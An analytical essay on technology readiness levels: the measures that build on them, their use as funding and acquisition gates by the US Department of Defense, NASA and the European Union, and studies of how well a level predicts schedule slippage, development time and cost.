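
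Jimenez and Mavris (2014), in *Characterization of Technology Integration Based on Technology Readiness Levels*, object to rating integration separately. They regard it as part of a technology's readiness, so they described the integration work that belongs at each of the nine levels. According to Olechowski and colleagues, Jimenez and Mavris doubt that the integration scale suits every kind of system, and they reject both the averaging and the assumption that technology and integration levels are independent.

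The first two doubts seem justified. If an interface can't reach 9 until the technologies have flown, a successful flight raises both ratings, and the formula counts the same evidence twice. The 2009 definitions also suit data links better than hardware. At level 6, two technologies must be able to "accept, translate, and structure information", which makes little sense for a hinge bolted to a panel. In a talk, *The TRA Tool*, Popovich (2025), a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, traces the first definitions to a standard model of how computers communicate over a network. Newer definitions follow the technology scale more closely, with tests in a laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5. He still questions whether one number can describe an interface that is, for instance, both mechanical and electrical.

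### What organisations do with the scores

A systems engineering team at John Deere tried Sauser's score on one project and gave it up. One member told Olechowski and colleagues that the matrix multiplication "fell apart right away", but the researchers don't report why. A technologist at NASA said that everybody wants a measure for whole systems but nobody has come up with a useful one. The researchers doubt that one number can describe a complex system and would rather see better charts of the parts' levels.

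GAO reports that several programmes have used a later form of the method successfully, though it has a shorter track record than ordinary readiness assessments. Many of the experts GAO consulted thought the ordinary scale already covers integration, since its higher levels require a technology to work within a system. Others worried about judging a system with many parts and interfaces by the levels of a few critical technologies.

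One team's failure and the reports of satisfied customers are only anecdotal evidence, so they don't show whether the score is useful or predicts anything. The score's inventors were not fully satisfied with it. In a later project summary, Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez wrote that they needed to go back to the beginning of its development to deal with recurring issues.

Even so, engineers continue to build on Sauser's score. Ross reworked it to include how ready a manufacturer is to produce the parts. Popovich's software searches a digital model of a spacecraft and reports the lowest level among the parts, the average level and Sauser's score. He considers the first two too simple for a complex system, but notes that the written definitions of Sauser's levels don't always match the mathematics. He hopes to run the calculation on past programmes to learn how the score normally rises, which suggests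 that users still have little to compare a new project with.

### Rating the difficulty of the next step

None of these methods can distinguish BP's valves from the new hinge. Both are at level 3, but the valves need a session in a pressure chamber, while the hinge may need a different alloy. The Department of Defense's 2009 deskbook, quoted by Kujawski, acknowledges that a level doesn't indicate how hard the next one will be to reach.

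Mankins's companion measure, the research and development degree of difficulty, has five grades, each with a rough probability that a normal research effort will succeed. At the first grade the probability is about 99 percent, and one approach, pursued briefly, should be enough. At the fifth it is about 20 percent, because success depends on a fundamental breakthrough. For the harder grades, Mankins recommended pursuing more than one approach at once.

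James Bilbro, a technologist who worked at NASA, developed the advancement degree of difficulty (AD2). Its nine grades range from 1, where existing hardware will work with little or no change, to 9, where the work is outside anyone's experience and nobody has identified a workable approach.

In NASA's handbook, this difficulty rating is the second half of a technology assessment. Reviewers first establish each technology's level and then ask what it would take to reach the next one. In later assessments, the project's managers use the answers to choose alternative technologies, fallback positions and acceptable reductions in performance. NASA also uses this second half to deal with systems that have several immature parts, which the weakest-link rule treats the same as systems with one. The last assessment, just before the preliminary design review, does not include difficulty.

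Probabilities have a clear advantage over levels because it makes sense to multiply them. If a goal needs ten technologies, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35 percent. For a distant goal, the number of unfinished technologies can therefore matter as much as the state of the worst one. However, Mankins's percentages are estimates, and independence is doubtful because technologies in the same project may share a budget, a supplier or a mistaken assumption.

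A difficulty rating is also harder to check than a level because it is a forecast. Reviewers can check a level by asking for the report of a past test, but they can't confirm a difficulty rating until someone has tried the work. People who overrate a technology they favour will probably also underrate the difficulty of finishing it.

Olechowski and colleagues found that neither rating was popular in industry, and their NASA interviewees said the agency had no standard way of estimating the effort needed to progress. BP gave its managers something simpler, a bar chart that showed the number of components at each level and divided each bar into low, medium and high difficulty. It was the most sophisticated display the researchers came across. The untested outlet valves would appear on that chart at level 3, but in the low-difficulty part of the bar.

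## How a level became a condition for funding in defence and in Europe

In the late 1990s, the US Department of Defense had no common standard for how mature a technology must be before it goes into a new weapon. The department planned to raise its yearly spending on new weapons to about $60 billion, 40 percent more than in 1997, and a Senate subcommittee asked GAO how the department could manage new technology better. GAO replied with *Best Practices* (1999), which proposed using NASA's scale to decide when to commit the money.

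### The audit of 1999

GAO's auditors studied 19 technologies from five weapons programmes and four from two companies, Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They asked each technology's managers what level it had reached when it entered a product's design, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. Four of the products were far enough along to have results. The last column gives schedule slippage, which is how much longer a project took than first estimated, as a percentage of that estimate.

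| Product | Levels of the new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | Engine and rotor 5; infrared sensor, helmet display and integrated avionics 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon (Army) | Acoustic sensor 2; four others 3 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | Solar cells 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | Adaptive cruise control and voice controls 8 | None | None |

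BAT was a small guided weapon designed to find tanks by their sound. A contractor proposed it in 1985, and Army leaders accepted the proposal and gave it straight to a programme manager, with little or no review by the Army's own researchers. The listening technology existed only in paper studies at the time, and the Army did not build a prototype of it until more than six years after the programme began.

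The Army wanted its Comanche helicopter to have modules that shared a processor instead of separate radios and navigation equipment, and an infrared sensor that would let pilots see further at night. The Comanche's manager doubted that either would be ready in time and asked to relax the requirements. The requirements officials thought him too risk averse and told GAO they would not accept a refusal. About ten years after the programme's launch, neither technology had passed level 5. The Army had rated both as moderate risks because it checked only whether a research project existed and was on schedule.

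Ford worked on voice controls for more than ten years before including them in the design of a new Jaguar in 1995. By then they worked as a complete system in the right shape and size for the car. The US Navy also waited before committing to a new periscope for its Virginia-class submarines. An ordinary periscope slides down a shaft through every deck, which largely determines where the control room goes. The new one was a set of sensors connected to the submarine by cables, so designers could put the control room elsewhere, but they would have had to redesign the submarine if the periscope failed. The Navy tested it at sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993, which put it at level 9, and made it a requirement only in 1995.

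In other cases, managers waited for a technology to mature or used an older one. The Marine Corps delayed a new amphibious vehicle from 1991 to 1995 because its engine was not ready. When a rubber-based system for ejecting torpedoes failed its endurance tests, the Navy used an older design on the first Virginia-class submarine and accepted slightly more weight and cost.

These cases are good illustrations but weak statistical evidence. GAO picked the companies for their success, and some of the weapons programmes it picked had known problems. The managers assigned the levels afterwards, knowing how the projects had turned out. GAO acknowledged that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace had also raised its cost. Voice controls for a car are also probably easier to develop than a weapon that detects tanks by sound, whatever level each starts from.

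GAO recommended that key technologies reach level 7 before the department commits to a cost and schedule for developing and producing a weapon, though most of the leading companies waited for level 8. It also wanted research organisations to bring technologies to at least level 6 before handing them over, and wanted programme managers to be free to refuse immature ones.

Héder describes this advice as a ban on anything below level 7 "in any circumstances", which is stricter than what GAO wrote. Defence staff who had used the scale told GAO that a lower level could be acceptable if a programme had plenty of time and money. They might want a higher level if the whole product depended on a single technology.

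### Why programmes did not wait

The department generally agreed with GAO, but the way it divided its budget made the advice hard to follow. Its research organisations received about $8 billion a year, a fifth of the research and development budget. They spread it over several thousand projects and normally took technologies only as far as level 5. The other $30 billion or so went to a much smaller number of weapons programmes. If a technology needed $100 million to get from level 5 to level 7, the money was often available only if it became part of a weapons programme.

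In 1992, for example, the Air Force began the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted laser weapon, as an eight-year research project meant to bring the laser and its beam control to level 6 or 7 before anyone designed a product. The project was to cost $800 million. In some years it would need nearly $200 million, a large part of the Air Force's research budget, and its funding was always in doubt. In 1996 the Air Force relaunched it as a weapons programme, with its two key technologies at levels 3 and 4.

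The relaunch won the users' support and the money. But the former project manager told GAO that the new programme paid less attention to the basic technical hurdles. It had to stage more expensive demonstrations to satisfy all the users' requirements, and these did not necessarily prove more about the laser.

The Air Force had started a weapons programme because the technology was immature and needed money. If the department had demanded level 7 without changing its budget, a manager in the same position would have had to abandon the technology or exaggerate its level. GAO recognised this problem and recommended more funding for research organisations to match their larger role. Unlike the department, a company also has customers who can reject a late or disappointing product, which gives it a reason to wait. GAO told Congress in 2000 that the understating of costs, schedules and risks was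 part of the problem with the department's incentives.

### Gates, waivers and a weaker law

In 2001 the department's deputy under secretary for science and technology endorsed readiness levels for major new programmes in a memorandum. The first deskbook on how to assess them followed in 2003. The levels became gates, decision points that a project may pass only if its technologies have reached a set level:

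| Decision | What it allows | Expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technologies | 4 |
| Milestone B | Engineering and manufacturing development | 6 |
| Milestone C | Production | 7 |

Milestone B matters most because that is when the department commits to developing a particular weapon. GAO had wanted technologies to reach level 7 by that point. In its reply to the 1999 report, the department endorsed level 7 for putting a technology into a weapon, but it also gave level 6 as an example of what engineering development needed. GAO answered that it had meant at least level 7, but the department kept level 6.

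Congress put a similar requirement into law in 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *§2366b. Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), a major programme could not pass Milestone B until the official in charge certified that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". This wording matches the definition of level 6, although the provision does not give a number.

The official could waive the certification in order to meet critical national security objectives, but could not delegate that power. After a waiver, every budget request and performance report for the programme had to state prominently that the programme had not met all the requirements, until it did.

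On 23 December 2024, Congress changed the title of this part of the U.S. Code from "certification required" to "factors to be considered". The current text, in PolicyRisk's *§4252 Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, lists 14 factors, including demonstration in a relevant environment. The official no longer certifies that the demonstration took place, only that he or she considered it. Congress also removed the waiver and the warning in budget documents. The official must still sign a record of the decision and send it to the defence committees within 15 days. On a plain reading, the law now lets an official approve a programme whose technology has not been demonstrated in a relevant environment, without needing an exception.

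Support for formal assessments had already weakened inside government. GAO wrote in its 2020 guide that some agencies had played down readiness assessments or questioned their value, and it hoped the guide would revive them.

### A faster route without a gate

Many expensive weapons programmes now skip Milestone B at first by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for programmes meant to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. The law does not count these as major programmes, even when they cost as much, so the rule for Milestone B does not cover them. Under the department's policy, the route is not for programmes focused mainly on developing technology, but the policy sets no minimum technology readiness level.

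GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started too early, with immature technologies. GAO defines immature as level 6 or lower, or below 6 for satellites, and some were at 3 or 4. Seven of eight programmes still on the route had not yet matured their technologies.

Another 11 programmes started without identifying any critical technologies, so there was nothing to rate. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after it put the programme on this route, and several turned out to be immature. The F-15EX fighter began with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and went into full production within five years, but it is a new version of an old aircraft, so it would probably have been quicker to develop than most of the others anyway.

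GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, as it had agreed to similar advice 27 years earlier. A year before making this recommendation, GAO had reviewed 106 programmes and found that slow development persisted despite recent reforms. In its reform strategy of November 2025, the department proposes using lists of critical technologies to oversee programmes on the fast route, but also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only how the parts fit together.

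NASA still requires a project team to finish developing its technologies by the preliminary design review, shortly before senior officials set the project's cost and schedule, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) counted 11 projects with critical technologies, nine of which had reached level 6 by that review. That record is much better than the Pentagon's on its fast route, but the NASA project teams assigned the levels themselves.

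### From spacecraft to research grants

Australia's defence department began using the levels after a review of its purchasing in 2003. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted them in the mid-2000s, and its 2008 handbook closely followed NASA's definitions and reused the thermometer drawing. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems. It has three examples for each level and lists the documents a team needs as evidence. ESA replaced its definitions with the standard, while NASA kept its own.

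The European Union then applied the scale far beyond spacecraft. In 2011 an expert group of representatives from large industries recommended that the European Commission use it for all its research funding. The group worried that European laboratories did well at the low levels but too few of their results reached level 9, a problem it called the "valley of death". It hoped that a common scale would help the Commission fund product development and demonstrations as well as research. Héder points out that many companies in these industries already used the levels because ESA and military buyers required them to.

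There is a reasonable case for a common scale. A funder that supports both batteries and microchips has to tell applicants whether it wants a laboratory experiment or a working pilot plant, and it can do that briefly by naming a level. Héder agrees that shared terms could help in Europe, where engineers train and work in very different ways, if each field has its own guide. He also credits proper assessments with making teams test and document their work.

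The Commission put the levels into Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Some calls for proposals set a level at which projects should start and another that they should reach. Others gave only a range. Héder found these in the documents for 2014 and 2015:

| Part of the programme | Levels |
|---|---|
| Paper-based electronics | Start at 3, reach 5 |
| Nanotechnology | Start at 4 or 5, reach 6 |
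| Many topics that cut across industries | 5 to 7, centred on 6 |
| Energy | 4 to 6, 5 to 7 or 7 to 9, depending on the technology |
| Fast Track to Innovation | Start at 6 or 7, reach 9 |
| Health; future and emerging technologies | None |

Horizon Europe, which replaced the programme in 2021, kept the practice. Its European Innovation Council has separate schemes for different parts of the scale. Pathfinder funds research up to about level 4, Transition takes results to about level 5 or 6, and Accelerator helps companies bring products to market.

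### What Europe left out

Héder argues that the scale had lost much of its detail by the time the European Union adopted it. NASA once required a higher level for rocket engines than for circuits, but the European rules have no separate thresholds for different kinds of technology. NASA also let its research programmes overlap by two levels to keep the division between them flexible, whereas European funding calls tend to have sharp boundaries.

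The most practical problem is the lack of guides to what each level means. Horizon 2020 defined each level in a single line, such as "technology validated in relevant environment". Space engineers can look up what that means in the ISO standard, but a team working on health care or services has no equivalent. In 2014 the European Association of Research and Technology Organisations (EARTO), which represents applied research institutes, recognised the need to tailor the scale to each field.

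Software is particularly hard to rate because its surroundings change, whereas space is much the same as it was in 1995. SHA-1, a method of producing a short digital fingerprint of a file, came out that year. At that time, not even a rich government could have forged a fingerprint. By 2015, computing had become so cheap that Héder puts the cost of an attack at about $100,000. SHA-1 had reached level 9 by working in real use for years, and then it became unsafe although nobody had altered it. Héder concludes that a level for information technology means little without a date and a description of the surroundings.

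Héder also objects to funding calls that stop in the middle of the scale. If one organisation has money only for levels 1 to 6 and another only for levels 6 to 9, they have to hand the technology over at level 6, and much of what the first team knows is not written down. He thinks one organisation should carry the work to at least level 7. He says NASA's research office generally did this through its focused programmes. He found nothing in the European documents about when a technology should change hands.

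The grants also look too small for the later levels. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found that most of the company's projects reached level 6 before the company had committed 10 percent of their total funds. Fast Track to Innovation offered at most €3 million to get from level 6 to level 9, about the same as other parts of Horizon 2020 offered for work at the middle levels. Boeing's costs may be a poor guide to those of a small software company, but they suggest that one size of grant can't suit both halves of the scale.

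Finally, the expert group wrote as if nearly every project should succeed, calling the return on investment in demonstration projects "de-facto guaranteed". Héder shows with simple arithmetic that this is unlikely. There are eight steps from level 1 to level 9, so if 10 percent of technologies fail at each step, only 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, reach the end. If 20 percent fail at each step, 17 percent do. Some of what the group called the valley of death may therefore be the normal failure rate of new ideas. Even reaching level 9 doesn't mean that anyone will buy the product. Australia's renewable energy agency has a separate six-level index for commercial readiness, which runs from a hypothetical business case to an investment that banks treat as routine.

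Héder worked from public documents, and hardly any of the projects required to use the levels had finished when he wrote. He had no data on whether they did better or worse than earlier projects, so his conclusion that the policy would probably do harm is a forecast. His strongest point is that the guides are missing, which anyone can check by reading the definitions.

### What an applicant gains from a higher number

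Héder predicted that without guides the levels would become "a subject of abuse in efforts to obtain EU funding". Suppose the engineer with the solar panel hinge has tested it only on a bench, which is level 4, and a funding call requires level 5. She gets nothing if she reports level 4, but if she reports level 5 she gets the funding unless a reviewer objects. She therefore has nothing to lose by claiming the higher level, unless exaggerating carries a penalty worse than rejection.

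She may not even have to lie. If she once ran the test in a cold room, she can call that a relevant environment, and the reviewer has little ground to disagree because the definition is only one line long. For at least part of their history, NASA and the US defence department had people from outside the project check such claims.

A call that also sets a target level creates the opposite temptation, to understate readiness. If a project must start at level 3 and reach level 5, a team whose technology is already at level 5 has a reason to report level 3, because it could then deliver the promised progress with almost no risk.

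In defence, programmes have other ways to get past a gate. A manager can leave a doubtful technology off the list of critical technologies or choose a route that has no gate. All of this can happen without bad faith, since people tend to rate a technology they favour generously even when no money depends on the rating.

Ford's system in the 1990s gave people less reason to exaggerate. Its research office could keep working on a technology for years without a place in a car. Before a vehicle team accepted a technology, both sides signed an agreement with targets for performance, cost, weight and quality, and the team could refuse a technology that missed them. The Jaguar team turned down a night vision system at level 8 because it cost too much. The manufacturer 3M similarly kept a fuel cell out of product development because it had not met all its targets, even though 3M had built 15 prototypes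 and its customers wanted the product.

A public funder has no product team that will suffer if the technology fails, but it could ask for the test report behind each claimed level, pay an outsider to check the largest claims, and hold back part of a grant until the technology passes a test that both sides agreed on at the start. Otherwise the reported levels will tend to match whatever the funding calls require, and researchers who later use those levels to study how fast technologies mature will partly be measuring the funding rules.

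## How well a level predicts years and cost

A manager who funds technologies at level 6 and turns away those at level 4 assumes that a higher level means a shorter wait. By definition, a technology at a higher level has fewer tests left to pass, but its level doesn't specify how long those tests will take or what they will cost. Researchers have tried to estimate both from the records of spacecraft, aircraft and weapons, mostly with small samples.

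### Delays in 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) carried out the most direct test in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. They calculated how far 28 NASA programmes had overrun their first schedules and grouped the programmes by starting level, which ranged from 4 to 8. The last column of the table applies the average slippage to an eight-year plan.

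| Starting level | Average slippage | Slippage on the fitted curve | Worst case on a second fitted curve | Average outcome of an eight-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% | 14.2 years |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% | 12.6 years |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% | 9.6 years |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% | 9.5 years |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% | 8.6 years |

The fitted curve for the average is

slippage = 8.29 × exp(−0.56 × level)

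where a result of 1 means 100 percent. Each extra level multiplies the expected slippage by about 0.57, so the slippage falls by a little over two fifths.

Programmes that started at the same level had very different outcomes, especially at low levels. On the curve for the worst cases, an eight-year plan that starts at level 4 could take nearly 25 years, while one that starts at level 7 could take about 11. But at every level, including 4 and 5, at least one programme finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues suspected that the successful programmes at low levels had built spare time into their plans, but they had no data to check this.

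They also worked out how much spare time a manager should allow. For a programme at level 6, a margin of 30 percent leaves a 50 percent chance of overrunning. A margin of 43 percent cuts that chance to 20 percent, and 56 percent cuts it to 5 percent. On an eight-year plan, the three margins come to about 2.4, 3.4 and 4.5 years. These figures assume that slippage follows a bell curve, and the sample was too small to test that assumption.

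The smooth curve also obscures a sudden drop in the averages, from 57 percent at level 5 to 20 percent at level 6, with little change at level 7. If this pattern held generally, it would favour the Department of Defense's gate at level 6 over GAO's preferred level 7, because waiting for level 7 would prevent very little delay. But with about six programmes at each level, one or two bad ones could have produced the drop.

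Slippage measures how far a project overruns its planned schedule, so it can't show how long a working system will take to build. A two-year project and a ten-year project can both slip by 20 percent. To turn that percentage into a completion date, a manager needs a separate initial estimate of the project's length, and for a very ambitious goal there may be no credible one.

### How much of the delay depends on the level

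Dubos and colleagues reported an R² of 0.94 for their main curve, which means the curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the data it was fitted to. They fitted it to the five averages, not to the 28 programmes, so the R² doesn't measure how well a starting level predicts an individual programme's delay. Suppose five programmes at level 4 slipped by 0, 20, 60, 110 and 200 percent. A curve could pass exactly through their average of 78 percent and still miss most of the programmes by a wide margin. Dubos and colleagues advised caution about the R² because the sample was small.

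*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined the same 28 programmes, along with Dubos and colleagues' claims about risk and probability. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reports that Conrow's own regression on the data set behind the 28 programmes gave an R² of only 0.26. When he repeated Dubos and colleagues' calculations and adjusted for the small number of data points, he got R² values of 0.52 and 0.02. If the R² is 0.26, about three quarters of the variation in delay comes from factors other than the level, such as the system's complexity or its manager's experience.

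The starting levels are also questionable, because each is a cost-weighted average, rounded down, that can hide an immature part if the part costs little. This probably weakens the measured link between level and delay, so a more accurate measure of a programme's starting point might predict delays better.

The two sets of results are compatible. Programmes that start with immature technology tend to slip more, so an agency with dozens of projects could reasonably use the averages to plan its budget, but they are much less useful to the manager of a single project.

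### Weapons programmes that began with mature technology

Defence programmes show a similar pattern. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covers 62 weapons programmes worth more than $950 billion. Costs grew by 32.3 percent in programmes that began development with immature technologies, and by 2.6 percent in those that began with mature ones. Olechowski and colleagues cite the same review as showing that programmes with technologies below level 7 were 20 months late on average and the cost of buying each unit rose by 30 percent, while the other programmes finished practically on time and on budget. A year earlier, GAO had found a similar gap in 52 programmes, with cost growth of 34.9 percent against 4.8 percent. The two annual reviews probably share many programmes, so the earlier result adds less support than a separate sample would.

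GAO's head wrote that the link between knowledge and cost "is real and predictable". The cost gap is large, but the successful group is small because only 16 percent of the systems had fully mature technologies when development began. Programmes that start with mature technology may also be less ambitious, as the F-15EX was.

The comparison also leaves out the time engineers spent on a technology before the programme officially began. Ford worked on voice controls for more than ten years and then put them into a car that was not late. If Ford had started the car project when that work began, the project would have looked badly delayed, but drivers might have got the controls at the same time. Waiting for level 7 makes a plan more accurate, and it probably saves money because fewer people are waiting for the technology to work. But these figures can't show whether waiting delivers the finished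 weapon any sooner.

Two other studies cited by Olechowski and colleagues seem to conflict. Katz and colleagues studied 37 weapon systems and found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. Azizian and colleagues found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance, probably because an assessment alone doesn't make a technology more mature.

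### Nineteen technologies and one very slow aircraft

To measure distance without relying on a plan, researchers need to know when a technology reached each level. The time it takes to move from one level to another is its transition time. Peisen and colleagues collected such times in 1999 by interviewing NASA staff about 19 aeronautical technologies. Twelve had complete records up to level 9, and the other seven had records only up to level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley reprint all the times, and these four technologies show how much they vary:

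| Technology | Levels 1 to 5 | Levels 5 to 6 | Levels 6 to 9 | Whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway grooves | 1.3 years | 0.2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Supercritical wing | 4.5 years | 1 year | 14 years | 19.5 years |
| Fly-by-light controls | 19 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 25 years |
| Tiltrotor | 6 years | 22 years | 19 years | 47 years |

A tiltrotor aircraft takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The tiltrotor took 22 years to move from level 5 to level 6, a step that took the median technology one year. Three of its four earlier steps had taken a year each, and a manager could not have predicted the delay from its rating.

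El-Khoury and Kenley used the 12 complete records to measure how uncertain the remaining time is at each level. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical case lies from the average, is more than ten years up to level 5. It drops to 5.6 years at level 6 and keeps falling after that. They concluded that the data support GAO's advice to wait for level 7.

That drop depends almost entirely on the tiltrotor. Without it, the standard deviation recalculated from their table is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 years at level 6. Uncertainty still falls as the level rises, from about 6.4 years at level 1, but it doesn't fall sharply at level 6. A single aircraft can't establish that very long delays usually happen before level 6, though one could argue for keeping it in the calculation because such rare delays are what a manager should fear.

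Even with the tiltrotor included, level 6 gives only a rough idea of when a technology will reach level 9. The 12 technologies took from 1.3 to 19 years to get there, with an average of about 7. A forecast of 7 years would have been wrong by more than four years for half of them.

### Four assumptions behind a forecast

El-Khoury and Kenley noticed that researchers who forecast from readiness levels make assumptions of very different strength, often without stating them. They arranged these so that each one builds on those above it:

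| Assumption | What it allows an analyst to do | What El-Khoury and Kenley concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies pass through the levels in order | Treat a higher level as leaving fewer risky steps | Supported |
| Each step has its own typical duration | Estimate a step from past times for the same step | Supported |
| The durations of a technology's steps are related | Forecast its later pace from its early pace | Supported for the early steps only |
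| The number itself measures maturity and risk | Put the level into a formula for cost or delay | Partly supported |

Most technologies probably follow the order of the levels closely enough for a manager to treat level 7 as less risky than level 4, although some skip a level and a failed test can lower a rating.

The main evidence for the assumption about typical durations comes from 582 US Army technologies from 2005 to 2009. El-Khoury compared, for instance, the time from one level to the next with the time for that step and the following one together. All eight comparisons showed a clear difference, so each step takes a noticeable amount of time and the scale has no redundant levels. These differences don't show that a manager can predict how long a step will take. The Army times also came from planned dates, read off charts to the nearest quarter of a year, rather than records of what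 happened. El-Khoury added random variation to imitate real delays, but that can't show whether the plans were realistic.

El-Khoury and Kenley recommend using the median rather than the average to estimate the time for a single step. The average time from level 5 to level 6 is about two and a half years, but it would be less than a year and a half without the tiltrotor. The median is one year either way. They also suggest bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded times to see how much the median changes. This gives a range without assuming a bell curve, which the times clearly don't follow.

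### Whether a fast start means a fast finish

El-Khoury and Kenley found some evidence in the NASA data that technologies that climb quickly at first keep doing so, but only up to level 5. The times for the second and third steps have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The times for the steps after level 6 have almost no consistent relation to the early ones. The supercritical wing, a wing shape that reduces drag near the speed of sound, took at most a year and a half for each step up to level 7, then 12 years to reach level 8. Fly-by-light controls, which carry a pilot's commands through optical fibres, took 19 years to reach level 5 and then only a year and a half for each remaining step.

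Peisen and colleagues suggested that a technology's speed through the early levels is a poor guide to its speed through the later ones because technologies usually change hands around level 6. A research laboratory does the early work, and a development organisation with its own budget, staff and priorities does the rest.

Some of the correlation between early steps may come from how the data were gathered. When NASA staff couldn't remember exact dates, Peisen and colleagues smoothed the times. One technology, a graphite-fibre bushing for jet engines, is listed at exactly 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, which looks like a total divided by eight. Such smoothing makes the times for neighbouring steps look alike even if they were not.

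El-Khoury and Kenley tested several ways of forecasting a technology's remaining steps from its completed ones. The best reduced the typical error by 15 percent compared with using the median for each step, and every method did worse on the last steps. They acknowledged that the improvement might be luck in such a small sample, and advised analysts to keep using the median until someone has tested the forecasts on more data.

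### Putting the level into a formula

Formulas such as Dubos and colleagues' curve treat the level as a quantity. El-Khoury and Kenley object, as Kujawski did about system scores, that the numbers 1 to 9 give only an order and could be replaced by letters. Nothing in the definitions of the levels implies that each step adds the same amount of delay or cost, as in a straight-line formula, or changes it by the same proportion, as in an exponential curve.

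Conrow tried to repair this by asking experts to compare the maturity of the levels two at a time, for all 36 possible pairs. He fitted their answers with

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × level³

On this scale, level 3 becomes about 0.7, level 6 about 2.9 and level 9 about 9.1. The experts put a technology at level 6 less than a third of the way up, although it has passed six of the nine levels. El-Khoury and Kenley object that it isn't clear what an expert means by calling one level two and a half times as mature as another. They would prefer to ask experts about something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

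Their simpler suggestion is to treat each level as a separate category and estimate the gaps between levels from the data. They also recommend predicting the chance of an overrun instead of its size, since a low level indicates that problems are likely but not how expensive they will be. Both suggestions seem sensible, but treating levels as categories requires enough cases at every level, which few researchers have had.

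Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared NASA's times with those for technologies that the Department of Energy developed to stabilise leftover nuclear materials. They found the times from levels 5 and 6 to level 7 very similar, and concluded that one set of data could serve many industries. But the department had used a different maturity scale, so the researchers had to convert its scores. They tried 33 conversion methods and chose one partly because it made the two sets of times agree well. The similarity is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weak evidence that chemical processes and aircraft mature at the same pace.

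### The technologies missing from the data

All 19 technologies in Peisen's study reached at least level 6. The study includes none that stalled or lost funding before then, so its times cover only technologies that succeeded. This survivorship bias makes distant goals look closer than they are.

Suppose ten technologies reach level 4 in the same year. Six take 5 years to reach level 9, two take 20 years, and two never reach it. A researcher who studies them after 15 years finds six complete records and reports an average of 5 years. The average for all eight that eventually succeed is 8.75 years, and the two failures have no completion time to average. The tiltrotor is a real example of a slow technology that a study could miss, since its last step alone took 11 years. If researchers had gathered the data ten years before it reached level 9, they would have had no complete record for it,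 and the remaining technologies would have looked much more predictable.

A forecast therefore needs to include a chance of success as well as a time. In Héder's example, where 10 percent of technologies fail at each step, 43 percent get from level 1 to level 9. On the same assumption, a technology at level 3 has a 53 percent chance of reaching level 9, and one at level 6 has a 73 percent chance. A technology at a higher level is closer to level 9 in the sense that it is more likely to get there, even when nobody can say how many years remain.

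The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much worse. In a NASA database of more than 2,900 technology projects, over a third of the available records show no gain in level (Alexander 2018, *Parametric Cost and Schedule Modeling for Early Technology Development*). If a third of technologies failed at every step, only about 4 percent would get from level 1 to level 9. That is probably too pessimistic, because a project that gains no level may still leave useful results for the next one. The failure rate is also unlikely to be the same at each step. To measure the real rates, an agency would have to follow every technology from the start, including those it abandons.

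### Most of the money goes on the later levels

The cost of moving up one level also varies across the scale. In his 1995 white paper, Mankins described the cost of reaching the first two levels as very low and expected level 8, where engineers build and qualify the real system, to typically cost the most. The Boeing figure that Héder cites fits this pattern, since most of the company's projects reached level 6 before it had committed 10 percent of their total funds. A project can therefore have passed two thirds of the levels with about nine tenths of its funds still uncommitted.

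Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, tried to measure the steps between levels by their cost. They took the development costs of recent NASA missions and of several instruments on the Mars Science Laboratory, and matched NASA's project reviews to approximate levels. The costs formed an S-shaped curve, with the largest steps between levels 6 and 8. Correcting for the time each project had spent at each step reduced the differences between projects by 30 percent, which they took as a sign that unexpected events hide a steadier underlying progression. Their curve flattens near the top, whereas Conrow's formula makes the step from 8 to 9 the largest. The two scales can differ because one measures money spent and the other measures experts' opinions of maturity.

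Alexander, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had far more projects to work with. NASA built the database after its cost specialists concluded in 2011 that there was "no known good method" of estimating the cost of raising a level from actual data. He grouped about 400 projects by how many levels each had gained:

| Levels gained | Average cost, in 2015 dollars | Median on the fitted curve |
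|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 2 | $13.7 million | $2.9 million |
| 3 | $41.9 million | $17.6 million |
| 4 | $117.4 million | $30.8 million |
| 5 | $171.9 million | $87.0 million |

The average cost roughly triples with each extra level gained, up to four levels. The medians are much lower because a few very expensive projects pull up the averages. A manager who budgets the average for a one-level gain will usually have money left over, but will occasionally run far short.

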